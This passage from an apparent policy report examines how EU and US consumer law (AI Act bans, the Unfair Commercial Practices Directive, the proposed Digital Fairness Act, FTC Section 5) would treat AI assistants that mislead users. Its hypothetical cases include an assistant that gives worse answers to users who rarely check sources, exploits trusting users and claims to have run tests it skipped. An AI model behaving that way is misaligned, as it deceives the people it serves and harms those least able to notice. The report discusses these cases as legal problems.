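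Both bans require significant harm. This includes physical, psychological and financial harm, and its severity, scale and cumulative effects matter, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. A false answer about elephants wouldn't qualify. A system that puts less effort into answers for some users probably wouldn't either, unless it deceived those users about this and the consequences were serious. The maximum fine for breaking the bans is 35 million euros or 7 percent of turnover, according to Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*.

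### The average consumer and the Digital Fairness Act

EU consumer law can cover less serious harm. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, authorities usually judge a practice by its effect on an average consumer. The legal standard, as quoted by the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes this consumer as "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This assumes the consumer is at least moderately vigilant. But in browsing data from Chapekis and colleagues, people clicked on an AI summary's sources in 1 percent of their visits.

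Conventus Law reports that the EU's Court of Justice, in the Compass Banca case, allowed the use of behavioral evidence to challenge the assumption about the average consumer. The Dutch consumer authority wants to go further and write into the law that consumers have limited time and attention. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) objects that redefining the average consumer would create vague standards and upset settled principles.

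The directive has a second standard for vulnerable consumers. When a practice is likely to distort the behavior only of a clearly identifiable group who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, authorities judge it from the viewpoint of an average member of that group. This standard applies only if the trader could have foreseen the effect.

Credulity is the closest match for low scrutiny in these laws, but it doesn't cover people who doubt what a chatbot tells them and have no time to check, even though a system can mislead them as well as the credulous. Foreseeability is another obstacle, because a developer may say it didn't know its model had learned to tell users apart. A legal duty to run paired tests would make that defense much weaker.

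The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, 2026, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions before it can become law, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission could itself investigate some widespread violations and impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

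The proposal keeps credulity in the test for vulnerability and adds any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment. A recent bereavement might qualify, but being in a hurry wouldn't. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that vulnerability online depends on the situation, since exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can change how anyone responds to pressure. A policy brief by the DSA Observatory (2026), published before the proposal, recommended treating the exploitation of digital vulnerability as a breach of a trader's professional duties in its own right. This approach would suit conditional treatment better, because a breach would depend on what the company exploited rather than on which category the user belongs to.

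Two of the proposed articles come close to addressing the problem. Article 10 would ban all traders, not just large platforms, from using online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Whether a chatbot's answers count as part of its interface is likely to be disputed. Article 13 would ban harmful personalized pricing for minors and vulnerable people, but only if the trader is reasonably certain that a customer belongs to one of these groups. It doesn't cover the quality of answers, and it wouldn't require traders to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable. If a company's model learned to recognize trusting users without its outputs revealing this, the company could claim that it didn't know who those users were.

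The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026) argues that rules based on vulnerability may conflict with the principle that companies should collect as little personal data as possible. If companies had to record which users are vulnerable, that record would also give an AI system the cue it needs to exploit them. Rules that require equal honesty toward all users avoid these problems because companies can follow them without classifying their customers.

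Default settings also matter, because people who never read the sources may not read the settings either. For addictive features such as autoplay, the proposal mainly requires companies to provide an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that this leaves users to turn the features off themselves, and notes that 58 percent of consultation respondents who supported EU action wanted such features off by default.

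### Unfair and deceptive practices in the United States

The main federal protection in the United States is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In a 1937 case about encyclopedia salesmen, the Supreme Court wrote that laws "are made to protect the trusting as well as the suspicious." A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, on a matter that affects their choices. Section 5 does not list vulnerable groups, but when a company aims a practice at a particular group, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

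Treating users differently depending on whether they check could fall under this rule if a company advertised its assistant as equally reliable for everyone, or if the assistant claimed to have run tests it had skipped. A general warning that AI can make mistakes wouldn't necessarily be a defense, because it doesn't reveal that some people get more mistakes than others.

A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Small losses can add up to a substantial injury when many people suffer them. The developer's best argument would be that Ruth could have avoided the harm by opening the source, but she had no particular reason to look because she had no way to know that the system was giving her a worse answer than it gave Tomas.

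The penalties are weaker. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 unless the company has also broken a specific rule or an earlier order, or had formal notice that the practice was illegal. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ended one of the agency's main ways of recovering consumers' money. A developer may therefore face little more than an order to stop, and keep what it earned before anyone noticed. State consumer laws partly make up for this, because many allow fines and some let the people harmed sue, though people can sue only if they discover the harm.
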